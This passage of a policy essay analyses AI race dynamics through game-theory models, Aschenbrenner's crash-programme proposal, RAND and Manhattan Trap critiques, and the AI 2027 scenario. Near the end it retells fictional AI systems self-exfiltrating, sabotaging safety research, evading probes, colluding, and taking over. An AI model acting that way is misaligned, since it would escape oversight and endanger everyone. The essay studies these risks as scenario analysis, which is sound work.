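People who favour racing usually have a simpler model in mind, the prisoner's dilemma, which RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) traces to work at RAND in the 1950s. The police hold two partners in crime separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

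| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. Neither side can rely on a promise to hold back unless somebody can enforce it, because each would break the promise even if it were sure the other would keep it.

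The model can also include loss of control, in which AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, who can't stop them. In this version, both sides get 0 if that happens. If a race has a 50% chance of ending this way, whether one side races or both do, every expected payoff except the one for mutual restraint falls by half.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
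| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This game is a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag if both wait for it, and each prefers that to leaving to catch a hare alone, but a hunter who waits without the other catches nothing. In the table, A now does best by holding back if B holds back, and by racing if B races. With these numbers, the game becomes a stag hunt when the chance of losing control passes 25%, because a 75% chance of 4 is worth exactly 3.

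In a stag hunt, a state wants to cooperate as long as it trusts its partner to do the same. Here A should hold back only if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to hold back too. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) also describes the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, which is another name for a stag hunt.

Racing remains the best response to a rival who races in this example, because the danger is the same with one racer as with two. But a second racer could add to the danger. Suppose that loss of control has a payoff of −8 for each side, and that its probability is 25% with one racer and 50% with two. Against a rival who races, holding back then has an expected payoff of −2, and racing has one of −3. A state that believed those figures would hold back even if it were sure that it would lose the race. Much of the disagreement between people who want to race and people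 who don't therefore depends on how much danger a second racer adds.

### Which payoffs carry the case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise the racers' payoffs in three steps. They intend only the order of the payoffs to matter, so the last column is illustrative because it depends on their exact values.

| | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Confidence in the rival's restraint needed to hold back |
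|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | no amount is enough |
| More danger when both race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | no amount is enough |
| Doubt about a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | certainty gives only a tie |
| Gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | above one third |

They lower the payoff for a mutual race because they see several routes to catastrophe. These include a takeover by AI, misuse of AI that obeys its owner, a war to stop a rival, a chain of social breakdowns, and a gradual, unintended transfer of power to machines. Making AI do what its developers want addresses only the risk of a takeover.

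Advocates of racing argue that safety researchers need advanced systems both to study and to help with their work, so slowing AI would slow safety research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of systems, and so will have done less safety work by the time AI reaches any given level of capability. This seems right, but they assume that the same research effort is available either way. A race might bring more money for safety as well as for capability, although Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect most of the effort to go into capability.

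This first revision doesn't change what either side should do. Each side still does better in a mutual race than by holding back alone, so the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but with a worse result. Warnings about how badly a race would end are therefore not enough to stop one.

The next revision lowers the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3. Some of the reasons, such as theft and imitation, are the same ones that make a lead hard to keep. The other important reason is that an intelligence explosion makes loss of control more likely, and then no human holds the advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing no longer dominates, but this is true only of strict dominance. A state that is certain its rival will hold back gains nothing by racing, but a state with even the slightest doubt still does better to race.

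Of the three changes, only raising the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 makes holding back worthwhile. It would do so even without the other two, but a state would then need to be more than two-thirds confident that its rival would also hold back. The case for restraint therefore depends on whether 5 is a reasonable value. It assumes that states cooperate on safety, check one another's compliance and punish violations. States that merely happened not to race would not get it, and rivals find the necessary agreement hard to reach. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that few concrete proposals exist for enforcement strong enough to bind major powers. Verification looks easier because the largest computing clusters are hard to hide, though more efficient algorithms could make smaller ones dangerous too.

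The payoffs make racing look better than it should in two other ways. First, the payoff for holding back alone stays at 0 throughout, even though losing the race is less bad when a lead is less likely to be decisive. If that payoff rose above 1, holding back would become the best reply even to a rival who races. Second, the payoffs ignore the possibility that human extinction would be much worse than a rival's victory.

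Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race whatever happens. They think no real rival is like that. A state that races gives others a reason to believe they must race too, and can bring about the race it feared. The tables can't represent this effect, because in them both sides choose at the same time.

### Repeated play and a growing shared risk

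The standard remedy for the prisoner's dilemma in game theory is to repeat the game. Say each side receives 3 when both hold back, 2 when both race, 4 when it races alone and 0 when it holds back alone. If each side threatens to race forever after a betrayal, a side that betrays the other gains 1 in the current round and loses 1 in every later round. Both sides can then hold back indefinitely, provided each values the next round at least half as much as the current one.

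In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for RAND, Root (2026) modelled the United States and China in a series of games. In a single round, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for each country to sabotage the other. He then added repeated rounds, the option of a pre-emptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might make possible. Each addition made competition fiercer and the situation less stable.

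The result for repeated rounds contradicts the standard textbook result, and Shulman and Armstrong's point about cheating suggests a possible explanation. The threat of retaliation works only if the injured side can still carry it out. If one undetected burst of progress could settle the contest, there may be no later round in which to retaliate. A faster intelligence explosion would then weaken the threat, while a slow one might leave it intact.

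Root then adds risks that grow as both countries advance, such as misuse, misalignment (AI with aims its makers did not intend) and the spread of dangerous systems to others. Root argues that these shared risks could make cooperation to prevent proliferation possible, but would not guarantee it. This resembles a shift from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt. Because the risks accumulate, the rivals might begin to cooperate only after they are already in some danger.

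### When safer technology raises the total risk

If shared danger restrains rivals, making the technology safer might remove the restraint. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, works out when this happens. In its model, two states learn about a technology over time, moving at random through three levels of knowledge. In each period a state can wait or deploy any version it knows how to build. A more powerful version is more likely to win the contest, but the state understands it less well, so it is also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both sides. A state that reaches the third level can win without risk. A disaster lowers each side's payoff by 1, and losing lowers a state's payoff by e, which again represents enmity and is always less than 1.

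Unlike the teams in *Racing to the Precipice*, these states can wait until they know more, but the other side may deploy first while they wait. A state may therefore deploy early to win, or to stop a less careful rival from doing something worse. A company that considers itself more responsible than its competitors could, for the second reason, start an intelligence explosion it would rather have delayed.

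Suppose enmity is 0.3, the leading state is at the second level and the laggard is at the first. If the most powerful version available to a state is more than about 20% likely to cause a disaster, both can hold off, and they deploy a weaker version only if the laggard catches up. If the risk is between about 17% and 20%, the laggard still holds off. Below about 17%, both deploy the most powerful version they have.

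Making the powerful version safer can greatly increase the total risk, because it can lead both states to deploy it. With Stafford and colleagues' values for the other settings, neither state deploys the powerful version when it carries a 22% risk, and the chance that the contest ends in disaster is about 4%. If engineers reduce that risk to 16%, both states deploy, and the chance of disaster rises to about 17%. Even at a 5% risk, the lowest these settings allow, the total would be slightly over 5%, still higher than the original 4%. Stafford and colleagues call this effect risk compensation. When the model has several equilibria, they use the safest, so real rivals could face a higher risk than these figures suggest.

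A company that had been holding back from fully automating its research might go ahead if it had a better way to monitor AI researchers. But once both sides are going ahead anyway, each further safety improvement lowers the total risk. That point comes sooner when enmity is high, because hostile rivals were holding back less to begin with. Safety work is most likely to raise the total risk when rivals are fairly friendly and the technology is still dangerous enough to deter them.

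*Safety Not Guaranteed* also qualifies the idea that a close race is the most dangerous kind. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a smaller lead always means less safety when capabilities are known. When states can wait, a laggard that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, holds back until it catches up, so a close race is riskier. But a very hostile laggard that is not too far behind will gamble on a technology it barely understands, and in that case the danger falls if it catches up. Export controls or tight secrecy could therefore lead such a rival to gamble by keeping it just behind the leader.

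### What the models leave out

The players in these models are whole teams or states, each with a single set of payoffs, but particular people would decide whether to start an intelligence explosion. A company head or a president might personally gain far more from success than the average citizen, while facing the same chance of death in a disaster. Racing can be rational for that person even if the country as a whole is in a stag hunt. An agreement between two governments would also leave the companies within each country competing, unless the governments restrained them too, so there may be more teams in the race than it seems to the governments.

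Organisations can also keep working after the reason for a race has gone. Stafford and colleagues recall that the Manhattan Project's physicists worried about a catastrophe right up to the first test in July 1945, and that they went ahead partly because they feared a German bomb. Germany had surrendered two months before the test. The United States was still at war with Japan, but Japan was not close to building a bomb. A model in which each side only responds to its rival cannot explain why the work continued. The people who had spent years on it presumably had their own reasons to finish, and the staff of a large AI project might too.

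A mistaken belief about a rival can do as much damage as enmity. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that knew its lead was 0.4 would choose a safety level of 0.8 if enmity were 0.5. If it believed its lead was only 0.1, it would choose 0.2, and the chance of disaster would rise from 20% to 80% even though the rival's position had not changed. In a stag hunt, a mistaken belief is enough to start the race, because each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Intelligence agencies that exaggerate a rival's progress as a precaution could therefore increase the danger for everyone.

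Contributors to the volume by Kreps and colleagues disagree over whether the greatest danger comes from the race itself or from the ambiguous period before AGI. Sarah Kreps argues in her paper that faster development could make relations between the powers more stable. The models above don't test that idea because none includes an ambiguous period that faster development could shorten.

Finally, the models assume that everyone agrees about the danger. Suppose that in the two-team race, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, taking no precautions would make disaster certain, but the follower thinks the risk would be only 10%. The follower then has no reason to stop lowering its safety level before it reaches 0. To stay ahead, the leader has to lower its own level to 0.2, even if it understands the danger perfectly, and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 80%. If only the leader underestimates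 the danger, the chance stays at 60%, because the leader was already as careful as it could be without losing. Shulman and Armstrong expected the most optimistic or cavalier powers to be more likely to take the lead, but in this example the follower's optimism raises the risk even though it never gets ahead.

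## The proposal for an American crash programme

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays arguing that the United States must reach superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) before China does. It is the fullest public case for a crash programme, a state-led, heavily funded effort to get there first. Aschenbrenner accepted that winning would mean deliberately running an intelligence explosion, and he did not think this was safe. He wanted the United States to have a long lead when it did so, because he thought a short lead would make the process far more dangerous.

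### From automated researchers to military dominance

Aschenbrenner expected that AI could do an AI researcher's job by about 2027, and that hundreds of millions of copies would be at work soon afterwards. Together they might compress a decade of algorithmic progress, roughly a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency, into a year or less. Algorithms had been improving about threefold a year, or half an order of magnitude, so research at ten times the speed would yield five orders of magnitude in a year. In the worked example with r = 1.5, the same gain takes about twenty months, mainly because the pace has to build up to tenfold, whereas Aschenbrenner assumes a tenfold pace from the start. His timetable is therefore not much more extreme than the formula's, but it depends on the same generous assumptions, including enough compute for all the experiments.

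Aschenbrenner used the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead means in war. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, dug in and at least as numerous as the American-led coalition, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 31 tanks and 292 people, while Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks and between 20,000 and 50,000 people. Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a lead of two or three years would be comparable to the coalition's in 1991. In a very fast intelligence explosion, he thought a lead of only months might be enough.

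Iraq, however, had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition's advantage lay in equipment that trained crews already had in the field. Aschenbrenner replied that superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent too. Better sensors would find the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones would sabotage launch sites, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Fearon's countermeasures apply to most of these methods. The drones and interceptors also have to be manufactured, which a leader might manage in two years but not in two months. Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead of months would be enough relied mainly on hacking that could shut down a rival's armed forces, with smaller drone swarms and new biological weapons as further possibilities.

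Aschenbrenner rated Chinese models in 2024 as equal at best to those of second-tier American companies, but he expected China to make an extraordinary effort once the Communist Party understood what AGI would mean for its power. China could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, at perhaps two to three times the cost for a given performance. He doubted that the higher cost would stop a determined state, since AI chips make up only 50% to 60% of the cost of a data centre. He worried more about China's ability to supply electricity, because the largest cluster he foresaw would cost a trillion dollars and draw 100 gigawatts, and in the previous decade China had added about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total.

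American companies also had better algorithms, and he thought that within a few years this advantage might help as much as having a cluster ten or even a hundred times larger. But he considered the companies' security so poor that China could steal the key ideas, some of which a person could explain in an hour's call. If China stole the weights of an automated researcher, it could start its own intelligence explosion, and if it took fewer precautions it might finish first.

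In response to these fears, he proposed that the government secure the laboratories within 12 to 24 months, keep the big computing clusters in the United States and have the companies work with the armed forces and intelligence agencies. He expected some form of government project by 2027 or 2028, more likely through contracts and joint ventures than seizure. He wanted the United States to gain a lead of about two years over China. Once China could see that it had lost, the United States would offer not to interfere in its affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous systems.

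Aschenbrenner called an earlier treaty fanciful. He argued that arms control was stable in the 1980s because each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so secretly building more would not have threatened the other's ability to retaliate. But if a lead of a few months in AI is decisive, a state could gain that lead by secretly resuming work.

The later deal has a similar weakness, which Aschenbrenner did not resolve. China would have to believe an American promise of non-interference just as the United States was gaining the power to break it. China would also have to decide when, by his own account, "the incentives for first-strikes will be tremendous".

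### What has happened since 2024

Aschenbrenner was right that China would become a serious competitor. ChinaTalk puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and a 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, puts the gap at only two to three months. But theft from the laboratories, the route he feared most, seems to explain only part of China's progress. Chinese companies also benefit from distillation and imitation, which guards and background checks do little to prevent.

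Aschenbrenner's forecast that China might outbuild the United States has not come true so far. China adds more generating capacity each year than the rest of the world combined, according to The Cipher Brief, but Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. A shortage of chips seems to have held China back more than Aschenbrenner expected. But his claim about power concerned clusters much larger than today's, and it could still prove correct for those.

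The date he gave for automated research remains open. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it now builds the next generation of AI. Cunningham and colleagues found that this loop does not yet sustain itself, which suggests more caution. The deadline for securing the laboratories passed in June 2026, and no published estimate gives the United States a lead close to two years.

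The US government has not adopted the plan either. The Genesis Mission, which the Trump administration launched in November 2025, applies AI to science and is not an attempt to build superintelligence. The closest official endorsement came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In November 2024 it recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted by Katzke and Futerman). The Commission wanted long-term contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Defense Department's highest priority rating for the supplies they need. The government would have funded and prioritised the companies' work without taking them over.

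The Commission aimed at AGI, for which the argument from military dominance is weaker than for superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman point out that a state might gain more from spreading AGI through its economy than from developing it first. The Cipher Brief applies the same point to China, which often settles for models that are good enough and competes on price and speed of adoption. Alibaba's Qwen models, for example, have passed 700 million downloads. A crash programme to build the best model would not help the US compete on price or speed of adoption.

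In a 2025 RAND interview, *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security*, Jim Mitre, who directs RAND's work on global and emerging risks, called a Manhattan-style effort perfectly sensible for someone whose only concern is keeping the American lead. But he said it might also spur China to race and make the world less stable. The wartime Manhattan Project tried to hide its existence from its enemies, whereas a commission recommended this programme to Congress in a published report.

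### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman reply most directly to Aschenbrenner. They assume, for the sake of argument, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. They argue that anyone who accepts both assumptions should be afraid to race.

Their most distinctive point is that an American project could lead to war. If the project could disarm China, Chinese leaders would have to treat it as a threat to their country's existence. They might attack the data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, betting that the United States would rather keep the war limited than risk its cities. Without strong security, China could steal the research and the project would gain no lead. Security strong enough to prevent the theft would give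 China more reason to use force.

Katzke and Futerman see only a few ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war, and each weakens the case for racing:

| What would have to be true | Why it does not help |
|---|---|
| China does not understand what superintelligence could do | Then China is not racing, and the United States has no need to hurry |
| The United States can hide how far it has got | Data centres, power use and supply chains would probably give the project away |
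| China believes it can still win | Then the race is close, and nobody has time to spare for safety |

If the project escaped attack, the United States would still have to control what it had built. A decisive advantage requires a sudden jump in capability, because rivals could match or interrupt gradual progress. A sudden jump also gives researchers the least time to develop new methods of control, and a system that could overwhelm every foreign army could overwhelm the American one too. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, but they argue that the assumption behind the race makes it both more likely and more harmful.

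Even a controlled system could end American democracy, because it would give such power to the few people in charge of it. Katzke and Futerman add that a race requires speed and secrecy, which leave little room for the public or Congress to decide what the system may do. They doubt that the winner could still claim to have defended liberal democracy.

They acknowledge that a rational state might race anyway. In their example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. But the example leaves out war. If going ahead also carried more than about an 11% chance of a ruinous war, the combined danger would exceed 20%, and the United States should hold back.

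In Katzke and Futerman's version of the stag hunt, mutual restraint has a payoff of 10, a mutual race 1, racing alone 2 and holding back alone 0. A state should therefore hold back if it sees at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so they think inspections could be far from perfect and still work. This threshold depends heavily on the payoff for mutual restraint, since a payoff of 3 would raise it to even odds. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, agree that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country, whereas sabotage is the dominant choice in Root's single-round game.

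### When an assumption fails

Katzke and Futerman's argument depends on the rival being willing to stop. If China is certain to build superintelligence, the 20% in their example becomes 100%. The United States should then go ahead unless disaster is certain, provided that it considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control. In their own game, as in any stag hunt, the best response to a rival that won't stop is to go ahead too.

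Restraint can still make sense against a determined rival, but it needs a different justification. Suppose that a Chinese project alone would have a 30% chance of ending in disaster, that a race between two projects would raise this to 50%, and that each side would be equally likely to win a race that avoided disaster. If a disaster counts as a loss of 100, a safe Chinese victory as a loss of V, and a safe American victory as no loss, the expected loss to the United States is 30 + 0.7V from holding back and 50 + 0.25V from racing. Holding back is therefore better if a safe Chinese victory would be less than about 44% as bad as a disaster that might kill everyone.

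Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who said of the first atomic test that accepting slavery under the Nazis would be better than risking the end of mankind. They say their argument does not require anyone to share that view, but the argument does require something close to it if a rival will not stop.

A rival's determination may also depend on how bad it believes a catastrophe would be. The New Indian Express describes a race model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks. In one possible outcome, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. The laggard stops sprinting if it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but not if its chip supply is cut. If this is right, evidence of danger shared by American companies could do more to dissuade China from sprinting than a bigger American programme would.

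If superintelligence would not give a decisive advantage, the United States would have much less to gain by racing, and China would have less to fear. But China would act on its fears whether or not they were correct, so an American government that announced a bid for dominance could provoke an attack over a weapon that was never possible. In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), David Frelinger says that the contest is about expectations of the future, so both sides have many chances to misread each other.

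Katzke and Futerman are too quick to say that the United States has no reason to race while China is unaware. Aschenbrenner expected China to become aware eventually, and a head start built before then would provoke the least resistance. This supports quiet investment and better security, but it is a poor argument for a national programme prominent enough to alert China.

Katzke and Futerman's optimism about inspections also depends on a superintelligence project being easy to recognise because it would need enormous data centres. Companies now build such data centres for ordinary business, and the software loop can run in them without any new construction. The New Indian Express notes that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering everyday questions. Katzke and Futerman concede that better algorithms, or training spread across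 many sites, could make projects harder to detect. That would weaken their case, because it would make a treaty harder to verify and a secret race easier to run.

RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* describes a separate game-theoretic model, which suggests that timing matters too, because the threat of punishment deters cheating less once AGI seems close. A government also can't prove that its companies are complying if it doesn't know what they are doing. The researchers therefore recommend domestic licences, audits and registers of computing power as preparation for an international agreement. A government that began only once an intelligence explosion was under way would probably be too late.

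### Spending the lead on safety

Aschenbrenner agreed that an intelligence explosion would be dangerous, and argued that a lead over rivals would give a country time to make it safer. A country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it, for example by pausing for six months in the middle of the explosion or by moving much of its compute from making AI more capable to making it safe. He thought the United States could do this with a two-year lead, but that with only two months it would have no margin and would almost certainly race ahead without slowing down.

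In the worked example, the leader pauses when its research has reached ten times its starting pace, about eighteen months after full automation, while the follower carries on. The table shows roughly how far ahead in software efficiency the leader would still be.

| Lead before the pause | No pause | After a two-month pause | After a six-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 8-fold | level | behind |
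| 4 months | 27-fold | 8-fold | behind |
| 7 months | 90-fold | 42-fold | 3-fold |
| 24 months | 2,400-fold | 1,800-fold | 1,000-fold |

A country with a two-year lead could pause for six months as a precaution and lose almost nothing that matters. ChinaTalk puts the present gap at seven months at most, so the same pause would use up nearly all of it. Aschenbrenner's answer to the safety objection is sound for the lead he hoped for, but the United States doesn't have that lead, and a crash programme might shrink its present one if it spurred China to race.

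The leader must also know how far ahead it is. Aschenbrenner warned of stolen model weights and of a Chinese effort that could move faster by taking fewer precautions. Officials who shared those fears would struggle to be sure of any lead. They might mistake a two-year lead for a two-month one and rush unnecessarily.

Generals, as well as safety researchers, would want to use the time. They would want it for developing weapons that could make the advantage permanent, and they could cite Aschenbrenner's claim that months could be decisive. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent because it continued after Germany surrendered. A government that intended to use its lead for caution could make that intention more credible by deciding beforehand which test results would cause a pause and who could order it.

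A pause at that stage could be very productive. If automated researchers did safety work ten times as fast as people do today, they would do five years' work in six months. However, the people in charge would be relying on the systems whose trustworthiness was in doubt.

The United States may do better to use its lead in compute for safety than its lead in time. If both sides had equal numbers of chips, a leader four months ahead that gave half its chips to safety work from the day it automated its research would lose its lead after eight months. But if the United States really has nine times China's compute, it could give half to safety and still have more than four times China's total for everything else. No single American company can do this while the others race, but a national programme could, because it would pool their chips and end the race between them.

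This is a better argument for a crash programme than Aschenbrenner's two-year lead. But a crash programme is not strictly necessary, since a law could make every company reserve the same share of its compute for safety. A law would also avoid putting all the chips under a single chain of command, which is the concentration of power that Katzke and Futerman fear.

### Keeping the options open

RAND researchers have looked for strategies that do not commit the United States to a race or to a halt. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) compares six broad strategies and lists steps that the country would be unlikely to regret under any of them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. It proposes that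 the United States make its AI industry more resilient and deter conflict over AI while it keeps developing the technology. A country that could withstand a rival's breakthrough would lose less by coming second, which in the race models raises the payoff for holding back alone.

A longer RAND paper from 2026, *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence*, proposes a strategy called Freedom of Action. The United States would seek an advantage over its rivals while trying to ensure that humanity survives with control over its future. According to Clark's summary in *Import AI 473* (2026), the plan includes money for AI safety, better knowledge of what AI systems at home and abroad can do, tools for verifying future agreements, reform of the national security agencies and emergency plans for a crisis.

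The plan compares seven strategies. A crash programme of Aschenbrenner's kind comes closest to "dominance", in which the United States leads development and suppresses other countries' efforts. The alternatives include developing superintelligence jointly with China, a verified global halt, and a strategy of deterrence in which the United States stops its own most advanced work and prevents others from doing theirs, by force if necessary. Another is to build self-sufficient settlements in case everything else fails. Which strategy is best depends on five open questions, and a bid for dominance needs favourable answers to most of them.

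| Uncertainty | What favours a bid for dominance | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| How soon does AI become too dangerous to be worth its benefits? | The danger is far off, or the lead is long enough to allow a pause | The danger is close and the lead is short |
| Can people and advanced AI coexist? | Yes | No, so the winner loses too |
| Can countries agree to hold back? | No | Yes, so a safer route exists |
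| Can one country gain a decisive advantage? | Yes, and the United States can keep it | No, because rivals copy or catch up |
| Can anyone suppress a rival's programme? | The United States can stop China's | China can stop the American one, or nobody can stop either |

Aschenbrenner answered nearly all of these questions in 2024, while the Freedom of Action plan treats them as open. The evidence seems to favour treating them as open, given how his expectations about chips and the American lead have turned out. Several of the plan's measures would also be useful under almost any strategy. A government that can see what its own companies are building is better able to run a crash programme, sign a treaty or notice an unplanned intelligence explosion.

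However, Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks that keeping options open would take a lot of public money. He also thinks the United States now mostly follows the strategy RAND calls acceleration, which he compares to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes. Some preparations could also look hostile. China can't easily tell whether an American security agency is preparing to defend itself or to dominate, and it may respond as if the United States had already decided to race.

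Waiting also removes options. The United States can't suppress foreign programmes once they have caught up, or negotiate a halt once a rival's intelligence explosion is well under way. If companies keep automating their research while a president waits for better evidence, the companies may make the choice first.

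## The choice to race in AI 2027 and in crisis exercises

Several groups have tried to imagine in detail how people would decide whether to race. The best-known attempt is AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as its AI systems take over its research, and splits into two endings at a vote on whether to continue. Kokotajlo and his colleagues meant it as a prediction, not advice, and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

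In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that a vague story is more likely to be true, but a detailed one gives people specific claims to dispute. AI 2027's timetable was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the writing began. By publication, the writers still considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median forecasts were somewhat later.

### A company starts the loop

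In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain's leaders decide in late 2025 to focus on AI that speeds up AI research. They want to beat their American competitors, who are three to nine months behind, and China, whose leading company is DeepCent. They train a model called Agent-1 to excel at AI research, "hoping to initiate an intelligence explosion", and do the same with its successor. Nobody outside the company takes part in the decision.

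AI 2027 measures AI's effect on algorithmic progress with a multiplier. At a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier accounts for time spent on experiments but leaves out growth in computing power, which supplies about half of normal progress, so at a multiplier of 10, overall progress is only about five times as fast.

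| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's multiplier | State of its research |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | Agent-1 helps with coding but needs close management |
| January 2027 | 3 | Agent-2 is almost as good as the best human research engineers |
| March 2027 | 4 | Agent-3 codes better and faster than any person |
| June 2027 | 10 | Most of the human staff can no longer contribute usefully |
| August 2027 | 25 | DeepCent, two months behind, has a multiplier of 10 |
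| September 2027 | 50 | Each copy of Agent-4 is better at AI research than any person |

In AI 2027, the research multiplier rises from 4 to 50 in six months. The same rise takes a little under five months in the worked example with r = 1.5, so the scenario and the formula accelerate at similar rates. However, the formula's baseline is the pace of research at the start of full automation, while the scenario's is the pace of research without AI.

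### China responds

In mid-2026 China's General Secretary decides to catch up. China has about 12% of the world's AI compute, and DeepCent is about six months behind. The General Secretary has long distrusted software companies, but hawks in the Communist Party warn him that China can no longer ignore the race. He begins to nationalise Chinese AI research and sends most new chips to a guarded site at a nuclear power plant. His spies think they can steal OpenBrain's model weights, but perhaps only once, so Chinese leaders must choose between stealing Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model that will be harder to steal.

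In AI 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds in January 2027 that if Agent-2 escaped the company and wanted to survive, it might be able to do so by hacking into other servers and copying itself. The company keeps the model off the market, which also suits it because it wants to use the model for research. In February it shows Agent-2 to American officials, mainly because the executive branch is the only body that could still stop the company. Somebody suggests nationalisation, but the President's advisers, who come from the technology industry, argue against it, so he only adds security requirements.

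China steals the weights soon afterwards. The President orders cyberattacks on DeepCent in return, but China has cut its main site off from outside networks, and the attacks do little immediate damage. Both sides then move military forces around Taiwan. This is a security dilemma, in which the steps each state takes to protect itself make the other feel less safe.

By August the White House has a plan to take the data centres of weaker American companies and give them to OpenBrain, and it asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese ones. Chinese diplomats raise arms control without success, because American officials would rather lengthen their lead. OpenBrain's American rivals have already asked for regulation to slow OpenBrain down, and they failed too. In both cases, those who want restraint are behind in the race and have little power to impose it.

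Tighter security also silences some people who might object. OpenBrain's contract with the Defense Department requires security clearances, and the company sidelines or fires employees who sympathise with AI safety because it fears they will leak information.

### A vote of six to four

In September the safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company. Agent-4 does better on some safety research when testers add random noise to the model, as if it had been using some of its ability to sabotage the work. Probes of its internal activity pick up thoughts about deception and AI takeover, though these probes also give false alarms. The team wants to put Agent-4 aside and go back to Agent-3. The company's leaders are interested, but they consider the evidence circumstantial, and DeepCent is only two months behind.

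In October a whistleblower gives the team's memo to the *New York Times*. The public is furious, and the White House, already nervous, sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The committee is the first body in the story to formally consider whether to stop, and by then AI has been speeding up OpenBrain's research for more than a year and a half.

The worried researchers tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks and that continuing carries a serious risk of an AI takeover. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive. They say the United States would lose its lead if it slowed down, unless it could cripple the Chinese project, probably by military strikes, or negotiate a last-minute treaty. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes extra safety training and monitoring, which would let the work continue at almost full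 speed.

When AI makes algorithmic progress 25 to 50 times faster, a two-month lead equals four to eight years of progress at a human pace. The committee members who fear China therefore have reason to worry, provided that the rest of the scenario's assumptions hold. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other, so the outcome depends on two members changing sides. Those who vote to slow down do so because they fear misalignment and face heavy public pressure.

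### What follows from each vote

In the race ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain applies quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem, and Agent-4 designs its successor to serve its own aims. By November, DeepCent is three months behind. The General Secretary fears American-backed regime change and his own country's AI, so he offers unprecedented concessions for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" and he agrees with them.

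The same people who argued a month earlier against stopping because the lead was too short now treat their longer lead as a reason to continue. Aschenbrenner's plan depends on leaders who will use their lead to work on safety, which these leaders have no intention of doing. The American and Chinese AI systems later make a deal against humanity's interests, and in 2030 their joint successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

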